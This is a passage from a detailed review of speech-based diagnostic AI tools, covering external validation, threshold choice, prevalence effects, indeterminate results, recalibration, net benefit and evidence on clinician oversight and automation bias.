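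Testing a model on an independent external group can still reveal very little. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (Yan, Simons and Urovi, 2026) presents a model that uses a patient's speech during a flare-up to classify whether the flare-up is of asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The researchers trained it not to rely on the speaker's identity, which is sensible because models easily learn to recognize individual voices. The AUC was 0.73 on five Dutch patients and 0.92 on 22 English speakers from the Bridge2AI collection.

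The most obvious explanation for the higher accuracy in a new country and language is that the task had changed. Bridge2AI does not record flare-ups, so the model was separating people diagnosed with asthma from people diagnosed with COPD. COPD mostly affects older people, and Yan and colleagues describe no matching for age, so the model could have done well partly by using age-related differences in voice. They also used only 11 of the 39 available asthma patients, to balance the groups, although the AUC does not require balanced groups. Their confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 0.97, but for 22 independent people it would run from about 0.80 to 1.00.

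Pooled results can also hide how a model performs in the new population. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained depression models on English interviews from DAIC-WOZ and applied them to 50 German-speaking patients with multiple sclerosis (MS). This test is valuable because MS itself can slow and slur speech. But only four of the 50 patients were depressed, and the published results appear to combine them with 44 English speakers from DAIC-WOZ. The reported sensitivities include 41% and 65%, which are impossible with four depressed people but match 7 and 11 out of 17, the number of depressed people in the two groups combined.

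The best model had a balanced accuracy of 74% and identified 13 of the 17 people with depression, a sensitivity of 76%. On the English speakers alone, the same type of model with the same features identified all 13 who were depressed. If one trained model produced both results, it missed all four depressed patients with MS. These figures are compatible with no generalization, although Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues describe the generalization as moderate.

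They also rescaled the features separately within each dataset. Many researchers do this to remove differences between microphones, and it often helps. A clinic that does the same needs recordings from a batch of its own patients before it can score its first patient, so the batch is part of the tool and must be tested with it.

### Is any tool ever validated for good?

A developer who avoided all these faults would still have results from particular places at a particular time. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's performance varies because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over the years. One good external result therefore does not guarantee the next. They want fewer new models and more validation studies of promising ones, at enough sites to show how much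 performance varies.

The variation can be put into a number. Suppose a speech tool has an average AUC of 0.76 across many clinics, and the true AUC varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.04. About 95% of clinics would then lie within

0.76 ± 1.96 × 0.04

or between 0.68 and 0.84. A clinic about to buy the tool should plan for anything in that range. A study at one new site, however large, cannot estimate the 0.04. Speech tools probably vary more than tools based on blood tests or age, because laboratories standardize a blood test and nobody standardizes a consulting room.

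Youssef and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that recurring local validation should replace external validation of AI models in health. In their view, each hospital should test a tool on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterward, because results from elsewhere cannot establish whether the tool works for those patients.

Local testing is the right response to Van Calster and colleagues' objection, but a single clinic has too few patients for local testing to replace external validation. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the condition, a sample of 200 would include about 20 cases. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

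A small local test is much better at catching faults. The practice can run the tool silently for a few weeks, recording its output without showing it to the doctors. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 17%. Among 200 similar patients it should flag about 34, and the number would rarely fall below 24 or rise above 44 by chance. Suppose the practice's tablets raise everyone's score enough to cut specificity from 90% to 80%. Sensitivity would rise to about 90%, and the tool would flag about 54 of the 200 patients. The practice would know that something was wrong before referring any patients, and it wouldn't need reference diagnoses.

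A tool can flag the expected number of patients but choose the wrong ones, and the flag rate won't show this error. The practice therefore also needs reference assessments for at least a sample of flagged and unflagged patients. It should also count the recordings that fail and listen to some of them.

If the predicted risks turn out to be consistently too high or too low, the developer can recalibrate them for the site:

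log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

With few local cases, it is safer to keep the slope b at 1 and estimate only the intercept a, which moves all the risks up or down together. This corrects a uniform shift, such as one caused by a microphone. It cannot fix a poor ranking of patients, because their order stays the same. Recalibration also creates a new version of the tool, which cannot be fairly tested on the patients used to estimate a.

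Clinics can learn much more from local tests by pooling the results. Twenty practices that each gave the tool and the reference assessment to 200 patients would have about 400 cases between them. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 75% to within 5 percentage points, even allowing for similarities between patients at the same practice. The pooled results would also begin to show how much the tool's performance varies between practices.

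## Thresholds and prevalence: what a flag means for one patient

Even a tool that works as well in a doctor's practice as in its validation studies produces only a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as a flag. How much a flag should change the doctor's view of a patient depends on the tool's accuracy and on how likely the patient was to have the condition before the test.

### Choosing the threshold by its costs

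Lowering the threshold catches more cases and causes more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the threshold probability as the lowest risk at which further action is worthwhile. If the score is a well-calibrated risk and t is the threshold, then

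harm of a false alarm / harm of a missed case = t / (1 − t)

A doctor who would refer nine healthy people to find one with cognitive impairment has a threshold of 10%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The 74-year-old woman's tool had a threshold of 0.50. If its scores were true risks, that threshold would imply that a missed case is no worse than an unnecessary referral to the memory clinic.

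Researchers often choose thresholds by rules that ignore how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. One rule is to make as few errors as possible, but if 10% of patients are ill, a tool that never flags anyone makes only 100 errors in 1,000 patients. Another is to maximize Youden's J, which amounts to flagging everyone whose risk is above the group's average. This treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm at 10% prevalence but only 1.5 times as bad at 40%, even though higher prevalence does not make missing a depressed patient less harmful.

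Developers also have to fix the threshold before testing the model. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the error that results from choosing a cutoff and estimating its accuracy on the same data. The study pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9 with 44,503 participants and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In the full data, a cutoff of 8 had the highest Youden's J, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82%. In samples of 100 people, the cutoff that looked best ranged from 2 to 21, and choosing it overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. In samples of 1,000, the overstatement was 1.8 points. When every sample used the cutoff of 8, the average error was below one point at all sizes.

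The median study in the pool had 194 participants, so a typical study that picks its own cutoff probably overstates sensitivity by about 5 points. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. According to *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies*, 70% of such studies did not adequately explain their choice of cutoffs.

### Kintsugi's study in Annals of Family Medicine

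*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) is the main published evaluation of Kintsugi's depression tool. Three of the five authors worked for the company. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and paid them $5 each. Participants used their own devices to fill in the PHQ-9 and record at least 25 seconds of speech answering "How was your day?" The researchers trained a neural network on the sound of 10,442 recordings and tested it on 4,456 others from the same recruitment, so this was an internal validation.

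The tool reports signs of depression for scores above 0.5631 and no signs for scores below 0.4449. It recommends further evaluation for scores in between, which 920 people, or 21% of the validation set, received. Among the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% interval 69.0–73.5%) and specificity was 73.5% (71.5–75.5%), judged against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

Mazur and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimize false results, but do not state which participants' data they used. If they used the validation set, the results are too high, though the bias should be small in a sample this large. The exclusions matter more, because 6,574 of the 21,472 eligible people (31%) had invalid audio files. Paid online volunteers probably make more bad recordings than patients in a clinic, but a clinic would have some too.

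The study's supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials*, gives the PHQ-9 scores of the people the tool misclassified. Half of those it missed scored 13 or more, so the missed cases were not all borderline. Half of those it wrongly flagged scored 7 or more, so many had at least mild symptoms.

Sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, and specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may need better training on men's voices. However, sensitivity and specificity add up to 143% for both sexes, so the tool separates depressed from non-depressed men about as well as it does women. The shared threshold is stricter for men, which could be appropriate if depression was less common among the men, because the same evidence would then indicate a lower risk. Calibration results for each sex would show whether the stricter threshold was appropriate, but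 the study does not report any.

### The same flag at different prevalences

In the study, 69% of the people the tool flagged had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. A family doctor should expect a much lower figure, because just over 45% of all the volunteers scored that high, a larger share than in a family doctor's practice. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a US prevalence of 8.6% for major depressive episodes.

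The positive predictive value depends on the prevalence p:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The tool's sensitivity is about 71% and its specificity is about 74%. If 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, it would flag about 71 of the 100 depressed patients and 234 of the other 900. Only 71 of those 305 flags, or about 23%, would be correct.

| Patients with depression | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
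|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 247 | 13% | 98% |
| 10% | 71 | 234 | 23% | 96% |
| 20% | 142 | 208 | 41% | 91% |
| 40% | 284 | 156 | 65% | 79% |

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition. At 10% prevalence it is 96%, only six percentage points above the 90% of patients who were free of depression to begin with. A negative result lowers a patient's risk from 10% to 4%.

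The Ellipsis Health model that Karlin and colleagues tested on telephone calls would also produce a smaller share of correct flags where depression is less common. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 72%, and 56% of the callers in the test set scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. At that prevalence, about 77% of its flags would be correct, compared with 22% at a prevalence of 10%.

Even these figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, which is unlikely when the mix of patients changes. In its pilot study against the SCID, Kintsugi excluded people with Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, stroke and other disorders that might produce a false signal. Family doctors see such patients regularly, so more of the flags in that setting would be wrong.

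### Likelihood ratios

A doctor usually knows something about a patient before the test. If the patient has lost interest in his work and sleeps badly, his risk is higher than the practice's average. Likelihood ratios combine that judgment with the test result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.71 / 0.26, or 2.7. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, or 0.29 / 0.74, which is 0.39. Doctors commonly regard a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 as strong evidence, so a flag and a negative result are both fairly weak evidence.

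Suppose the doctor thinks the patient is 30% likely to be depressed, or odds of 0.43. A flag raises the odds to 1.17, or a probability of 54%. A negative result lowers them to 0.17, or 14%. If she would fully assess anyone with a risk above 10%, she should assess this patient whatever the tool's output, and there is no reason to record his speech. The result could change her decision only if her threshold lay between 14% and 54%.

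The calculation also assumes that the recording adds new information. If she arrived at 30% partly because the patient spoke slowly and quietly, the tool may be responding to the same signs, and multiplying the odds by 2.7 would count them twice.

### When the tool gives no answer

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes uninterpretable results, such as those from a poor recording, from intermediate ones, where the test worked but the value was not clearly positive or negative. The accuracy figures in Kintsugi's study exclude both.

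Kintsugi released its work openly after closing its commercial operations, a closure its founder announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. In the documentation for a later model, the company states that indeterminate results count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of sensitivity and specificity. Users can choose how many indeterminate results to allow, and a copy of the documentation, AlphaNeural's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, includes examples with limits of 20% and 35%. The example code correctly sets thresholds on one group of people and checks them on another.

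Chang's slides for the FDA committee also mention an indeterminate rate of 35%. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 75% among patients who get an answer, and that depressed and non-depressed patients are equally likely to get none. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 146 |
| No answer | 35 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 439 |

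The tool detects 49% of all cases, not 75%. The assumption about who gets no answer is reasonable, since people with indeterminate results in the 2025 study had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, the same as in the whole validation set. An indeterminate result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a patient with a 30% risk before the test still has a 30% risk after it.

Leaving out the hardest cases also makes a tool look more accurate. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a tool that correctly classifies 68% of each group when no one is left out reaches 75% by leaving out the 35% of people nearest the threshold. The 2025 results, with 21% left out, also correspond to about 68% accuracy with no one left out. Raising the indeterminate share from 21% to 35% would therefore raise reported accuracy from about 72% to 75% without any improvement in the model.

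*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with three rows, like the one above, and a conservative "intention to diagnose" analysis that counts every indeterminate result as an error. Under that analysis, the 2025 tool's sensitivity would be about 57% and its specificity about 58%. This is harsh if an indeterminate result prompts the doctor to ask about the patient's mood, but it gives a lower limit that a developer cannot raise by making the tool return more indeterminate results.

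### Recalibration after a change of setting

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a risk but often isn't one. Kintsugi's developers gave the depressed and non-depressed groups equal weight in training, which makes a model behave as if half of all patients were depressed. Its scores would then be much too high for a practice where 10% are. If only the prevalence differs, a simple correction is

corrected odds = original odds × new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds

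Moving from a prevalence of 50% to 10% divides the odds by nine. If Kintsugi's scores were accurate risks at 50% prevalence, its flagging threshold of 0.5631 would correspond to a risk of about 13% in the practice. If the training data for the woman's tool contained equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers, her score of 0.62 would correspond to a risk of 15%.

The threshold needs the same correction. Her tool's threshold of 0.50 becomes 10%, so the tool still flags her. If the supplier corrected the scores but left the threshold at 0.50, the tool would stop flagging her and almost everyone else. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early esophageal cancer, lists the decision rule among the steps where a change in prevalence needs attention, along with recalibration and performance assessment.

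Correcting for prevalence is not enough if the new patients differ in other ways. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) gives an example from outside speech research. Models that predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease were applied to later participants in the same research program, where the prevalence differed by 33 percentage points. The models still ranked people well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88, but the calibration slope was 2.06, so the predicted risks were too close together. If this were the only error, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 5%, and a predicted risk of 80% to about 95%.

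The researchers used half of the new participants to recalibrate and the other half to check the result. Platt scaling, which estimates only an intercept and a slope, brought the calibration slope close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, overcorrected with 205 people and left a slope of 0.14. A clinic with a few hundred local diagnoses should therefore use the simpler method.

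This check is still necessary when the average calibration error in the original data is low. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports an average difference of 4% between predicted and observed frequencies. Agreement was best at high predicted risks, but some predictions were too low in the lower range, where screening thresholds usually fall.

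### Net benefit

Calibration and AUC do not show whether using a tool is better than doing without it. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate cancer models, one with a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) and the other with better calibration, and neither measure alone shows which model a doctor should use.

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error, using the threshold t to weigh them:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

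Here n is the number of patients. A net benefit of 45 per 1,000 is equivalent to finding 45 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and on no one. In the table, the action is a full assessment for depression, 10% of patients are depressed, and the PHQ-9 has the pooled accuracy Levis and colleagues found at a cutoff of 8.

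| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assess everyone | 53 | 0 | −125 | −286 |
| Voice tool for everyone | 59 | 45 | 13 | −29 |
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 72 | 62 | 40 | 11 |
| PHQ-9 for 4% of patients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An unflagged patient has a risk of about 4% and a flagged patient about 23%, so using the voice tool is better than assessing everyone or no one only if the doctor's threshold for assessment is between those two risks. With a threshold below 4%, the doctor would assess everyone, and with one above 23%, no one.

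The table favors the voice tool in two ways. It leaves out indeterminate results, and it uses the tool's accuracy against the PHQ-9, while the PHQ-9's own accuracy was measured against diagnostic interviews. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity both at 88%. If the voice adds no information beyond what the questionnaire captures, the tool would have a sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 68% against an interview, and its net benefit at the 10% threshold would fall from 45 to 34.

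### The questionnaire as the alternative

The PHQ-9 is short enough for patients to fill in while they wait. In *The Role of Voice Analysis in Early Detection*, a letter responding to the Kintsugi study, Tenajas and Miraut (2025) describe it as efficient and easy to interpret in their experience of Spanish primary care. They see promise in voice screening but warn that false positives could cause anxiety and add to doctors' workload. Using the PHQ-9's pooled accuracy, a positive result raises a 30% risk to 66% and a negative one lowers it to 9%, a wider separation than the voice tool's 54% and 14%. The German hospital study by Bauer and colleagues, which judged both methods against the same interview, also found the questionnaire more accurate than speech.

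The developers reply that most patients never get the questionnaire. Kintsugi says that less than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening, and argues that answers for 65% of patients would increase usable screening 15-fold. The net benefit table supports the general argument at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, where using the voice tool for everyone does much better than giving the PHQ-9 to 4% of patients. At 30%, the voice tool does more harm than good. The voice tool also saves time on the telephone. In the calls Karlin and colleagues studied, case managers spent nearly 20% of the time administering the PHQ-9.

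But the 15-fold figure counts screening, not patients newly found to be depressed. Someone who visits four times a year and fills in one questionnaire has been screened, even though three visits included no screening. Doctors also recognize depression without a questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of people with depression in high-income countries go undetected, which leaves 50 unrecognized cases among the 100 in the example. A tool that detects 49% of them would find about 24, increasing the number of recognized cases by about half, from 50 to 74.

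It is more useful to compare the voice tool with a serious effort to hand out the questionnaire. If 61% of patients completed the questionnaire, it would find as many cases as the voice tool does with 35% of its results indeterminate, and would cause about 98 false alarms instead of 146. The developers' argument for the voice tool is therefore strongest in practices that cannot reach 61% completion.

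A practice could also use the voice tool to decide who gets the questionnaire. With the 2025 accuracy figures and 21% indeterminate results, the tool would flag about 242 of 1,000 patients and give no answer for 206. If all 448 of these patients filled in the PHQ-9, the practice would find 77 of the 100 who would score 10 or more, using fewer than half the questionnaires needed to screen everyone. This would be worthwhile if staff have to read the questions aloud, but hardly if patients can answer them on a tablet in the waiting room, because recording a voice sample takes effort too.

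Finding more cases helps only if those patients do better. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults for depression where follow-up is available, but Levis and colleagues note that trials have not established a benefit from screening. A developer who cites the low screening rate as a reason to use voice screening would need a trial comparing it with both the questionnaire and usual care, with patients' symptoms months later as the outcome.

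## Clinician oversight: what a human in the loop adds and how to test it

A voice tool affects a patient's care only through what the clinician does with its output. Developers usually leave the diagnosis to this "human in the loop", who is also expected to catch the tool's errors. Regulators may count on that oversight too, but clinicians can catch an error only if they have the information to recognize it.

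### What a clinician could check

| Task | What the clinician needs |
|---|---|
| Judge whether the recording is usable | Playback, a transcript that labels the speakers, and a warning about noise |
| Decide whether the patient resembles the people in the validation studies | The ages, languages, settings and excluded illnesses in those studies, with results for each subgroup |
| Weigh the result against other evidence | The risk that a flag implies in her own practice, and the main features behind the score |
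| Override the result | Her own assessment, made before she saw the result, and the time and authority to act on it |
| Report failures | The patient's eventual diagnosis, a record of the tool's output, and someone to send the report to |

Clinicians are well placed to judge the recording and the patient. A nurse can hear a fan running or a husband supplying words, and a doctor knows whether her patient has had a stroke. Kintsugi excluded people with stroke from its pilot study, so a doctor who knows this has good reason to disregard the result for such a patient. Neither check requires understanding the classifier, but both are difficult if the screen shows only a flag.

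Reporting failures is harder because doctors see some errors much sooner than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool raised 90 false alarms and missed 20 cases. The memory clinic would report the false alarms within months, but the doctor might not learn of the missed cases until years later, if ever. The tool's flags would therefore seem unreliable to her, and its negative results would seem safe.

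### Two difficulties with speech

A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a chest X-ray can look at the X-ray herself. With a voice tool she can replay the recording, but much of what the classifier uses is inaudible. Uy and colleagues sorted their 68 mental health studies by the kind of feature behind the main finding. In 29 studies the feature was something a clinician can hear, such as speaking rate. In 26 it was a computed number related to an audible quality, such as jitter, and in 13 it was purely technical. Most of the 68 studies also examined technical features such as embeddings.

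Audible features are hard to check too. A doctor may notice long pauses but cannot tell whether they filled 30% or 38% of the minute, a difference that could decide whether the tool flags the patient. Berisha and Liss note that speech ratings vary between raters and even when the same rater repeats them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify. If that holds for speech, doctors will defer to a voice tool more than its accuracy justifies.

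The other difficulty is that the doctor has already heard the patient and so may count the same evidence twice. Tonn, Seule and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digital Content-Free Speech Analysis Tool to Measure Affective Distress in Mental Health* that a trained listener can learn about a speaker's psychological state from the voice, whatever the words.

Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of depression before the visit. The doctor thinks he sounds depressed, and her judgment of how patients sound has the same accuracy as Kintsugi's tool, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%. The tool then flags him.

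| Overlap between her impression and the tool | Risk after both |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each group | 29% |
| Complete | 23% |

A doctor who treats the two signs as independent would put the patient's risk at 45%, when it could be half that. Writing down an estimate before seeing the tool's result helps her notice how much the result changes her estimate, but it does not remove the overlap between the signs.

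The overlap can be greater when a tool analyzes the whole conversation. Uy and colleagues describe a study by Aldeneh and colleagues in which the way clinicians spoke on the telephone changed with the patient's mood. A tool that uses such cues could detect the clinician's suspicion and report it back to the clinician as a finding.

Specialists in voice disorders have a better independent check on a model's output than clinicians assessing depression, because they can look at the larynx. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders* recommends that AI supplement listening and laryngeal imaging, not replace them. Depression has no comparable image, so the independent evidence has to come mainly from the patient's history and answers.

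### Biased models and their explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a model is biased. The study randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, including the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

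Participants judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. As Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction.

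Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. A tool would therefore lower average accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way. With heatmaps, the loss was 2.3 points smaller, a difference that chance could explain (−2.7 to 7.2), even though some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

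The planted bias closely resembles the age shortcut in the Pitt corpus. Explanations would probably help even less with speech, because a heatmap for a recording would mark moments in time. If it highlighted a pause, the doctor could not tell whether the model had responded to the pause's length or to the background noise during it.

Explanations add little to clinicians' accuracy when the predictions are already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmap-style explanations were added. The second gain was not statistically significant.

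### Automation bias in other experiments

The largest effect comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

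| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were staged, so the figures cannot be used to predict how radiologists behave with a real product. But an error rate of 12 in 40 is not extreme for a speech tool. At 10% prevalence, Kintsugi's tool would misclassify about 263 of every 1,000 patients who got an answer.

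*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that underlines signs of autism in written records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two of them with the tool. Accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the tool's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. The percentages imply only about ten decisions with a wrong suggestion, roughly four of them by trainees, so the trainees' result is a cause for concern but not a reliable estimate of their accuracy. Clinicians were highly confident whether or not the tool was right, so their confidence would not have exposed the errors.

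Less experienced clinicians often have the most to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. This matters for speech tools because many intended users are family doctors and nurses with no special training in speech.

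Automation bias is not universal. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, clinicians accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with work by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment. A family doctor interpreting a voice score is less able to rely on their own judgment than those dermatologists, who were specialists looking at images of the kind they see every day.

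Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning made 175 students less likely to pick up an AI's bias when they classified invented tissue samples by color. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable. The warning may have helped the students because they could check each answer by looking at the colors. A warning on a voice tool may achieve little if the doctor has no way to act on it.

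These experiments mostly concern errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt her. Voice screening can lead to errors of omission because a doctor who sees "no signs of depression" may skip a question about mood that she would otherwise have asked.

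### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

A tool can mislead clinicians in some cases and still help them overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the combination did better.

| The combination compared with | Effect |
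|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which made the combination more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

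Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The experiments covered many tasks besides medicine, and their results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one tool.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these results are too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. Human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when participants got explanations without this feedback (−0.31), and tended to do better when participants got both (+0.30), though the 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies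 could explain the contrast.

If clinicians need feedback to benefit from explanations, family practice is a bad place to learn, since doctors there rarely discover which unflagged patients were ill. A developer could compensate by training clinicians on recordings with confirmed diagnoses, including cases the tool gets wrong. Clinicians would judge each case, see the tool's output and then learn the diagnosis.

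### Almost no evidence from speech tools

Very few published studies examine clinicians using speech biomarkers, and the closest ones do not measure diagnostic decisions. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* showed future psychotherapists a sample screen of mood scores computed from patients' voices. It measured their attitudes toward such a tool, but not whether the scores improved their decisions.

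Zolnoori's *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* describes a project that combines recorded visits, nursing notes and health records from 114 home care patients in New York. The planned evaluation covers accuracy, calibration and subgroups, but not whether nurses make better decisions with the model's output. The model uses features of the interaction between nurse and patient, and nurses spoke more than patients in the recordings (a median of 842 words per visit against 589), so its output could reflect a nurse's existing suspicions.

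*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is closer in design. It is a randomized study of an AI that gives spoken suggestions while doctors question a simulated patient, and it also looked for overreliance. But the AI uses what people say during the consultation, which a doctor can check, rather than how the patient sounds.

The evidence on clinician oversight of speech tools is indirect because it comes mainly from studies of images and written cases, where clinicians can inspect the same material the AI analyzes.

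### When an override makes things worse

Oversight has a cost if the tool is better than the clinician. Whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, exactly one of them is right, so giving the doctor the last word helps only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements. If their errors are unrelated, the figures are:

| | Doctor alone | Tool alone | Doctor right when they disagree |
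|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool | 80% | 70% | 63% |
| Stronger tool | 70% | 85% | 29% |

With the stronger tool, a doctor who overrides every result she disagrees with lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%. She could still improve on the tool by overriding selectively, but she would need to know which disagreements she is right about.

General diagnostic AI now performs well enough to make the value of clinician oversight a practical question. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system of AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard published cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an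 AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency department cases.

Access to a model does not automatically help doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomized 50 physicians to use a language model or only their usual resources. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

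These results seriously challenge the assumption that a human in the loop always makes diagnosis safer. They do not show that doctors should defer to speech classifiers, mainly because the two kinds of AI have very different information. MAI-DxO can request information about symptoms and order a scan. A speech classifier has perhaps a minute of sound, while the doctor has the history, the medicines and the chance to ask another question. A language model's output can also include reasons that a doctor can look up, whereas a voice score comes with little explanation for the doctor to assess.

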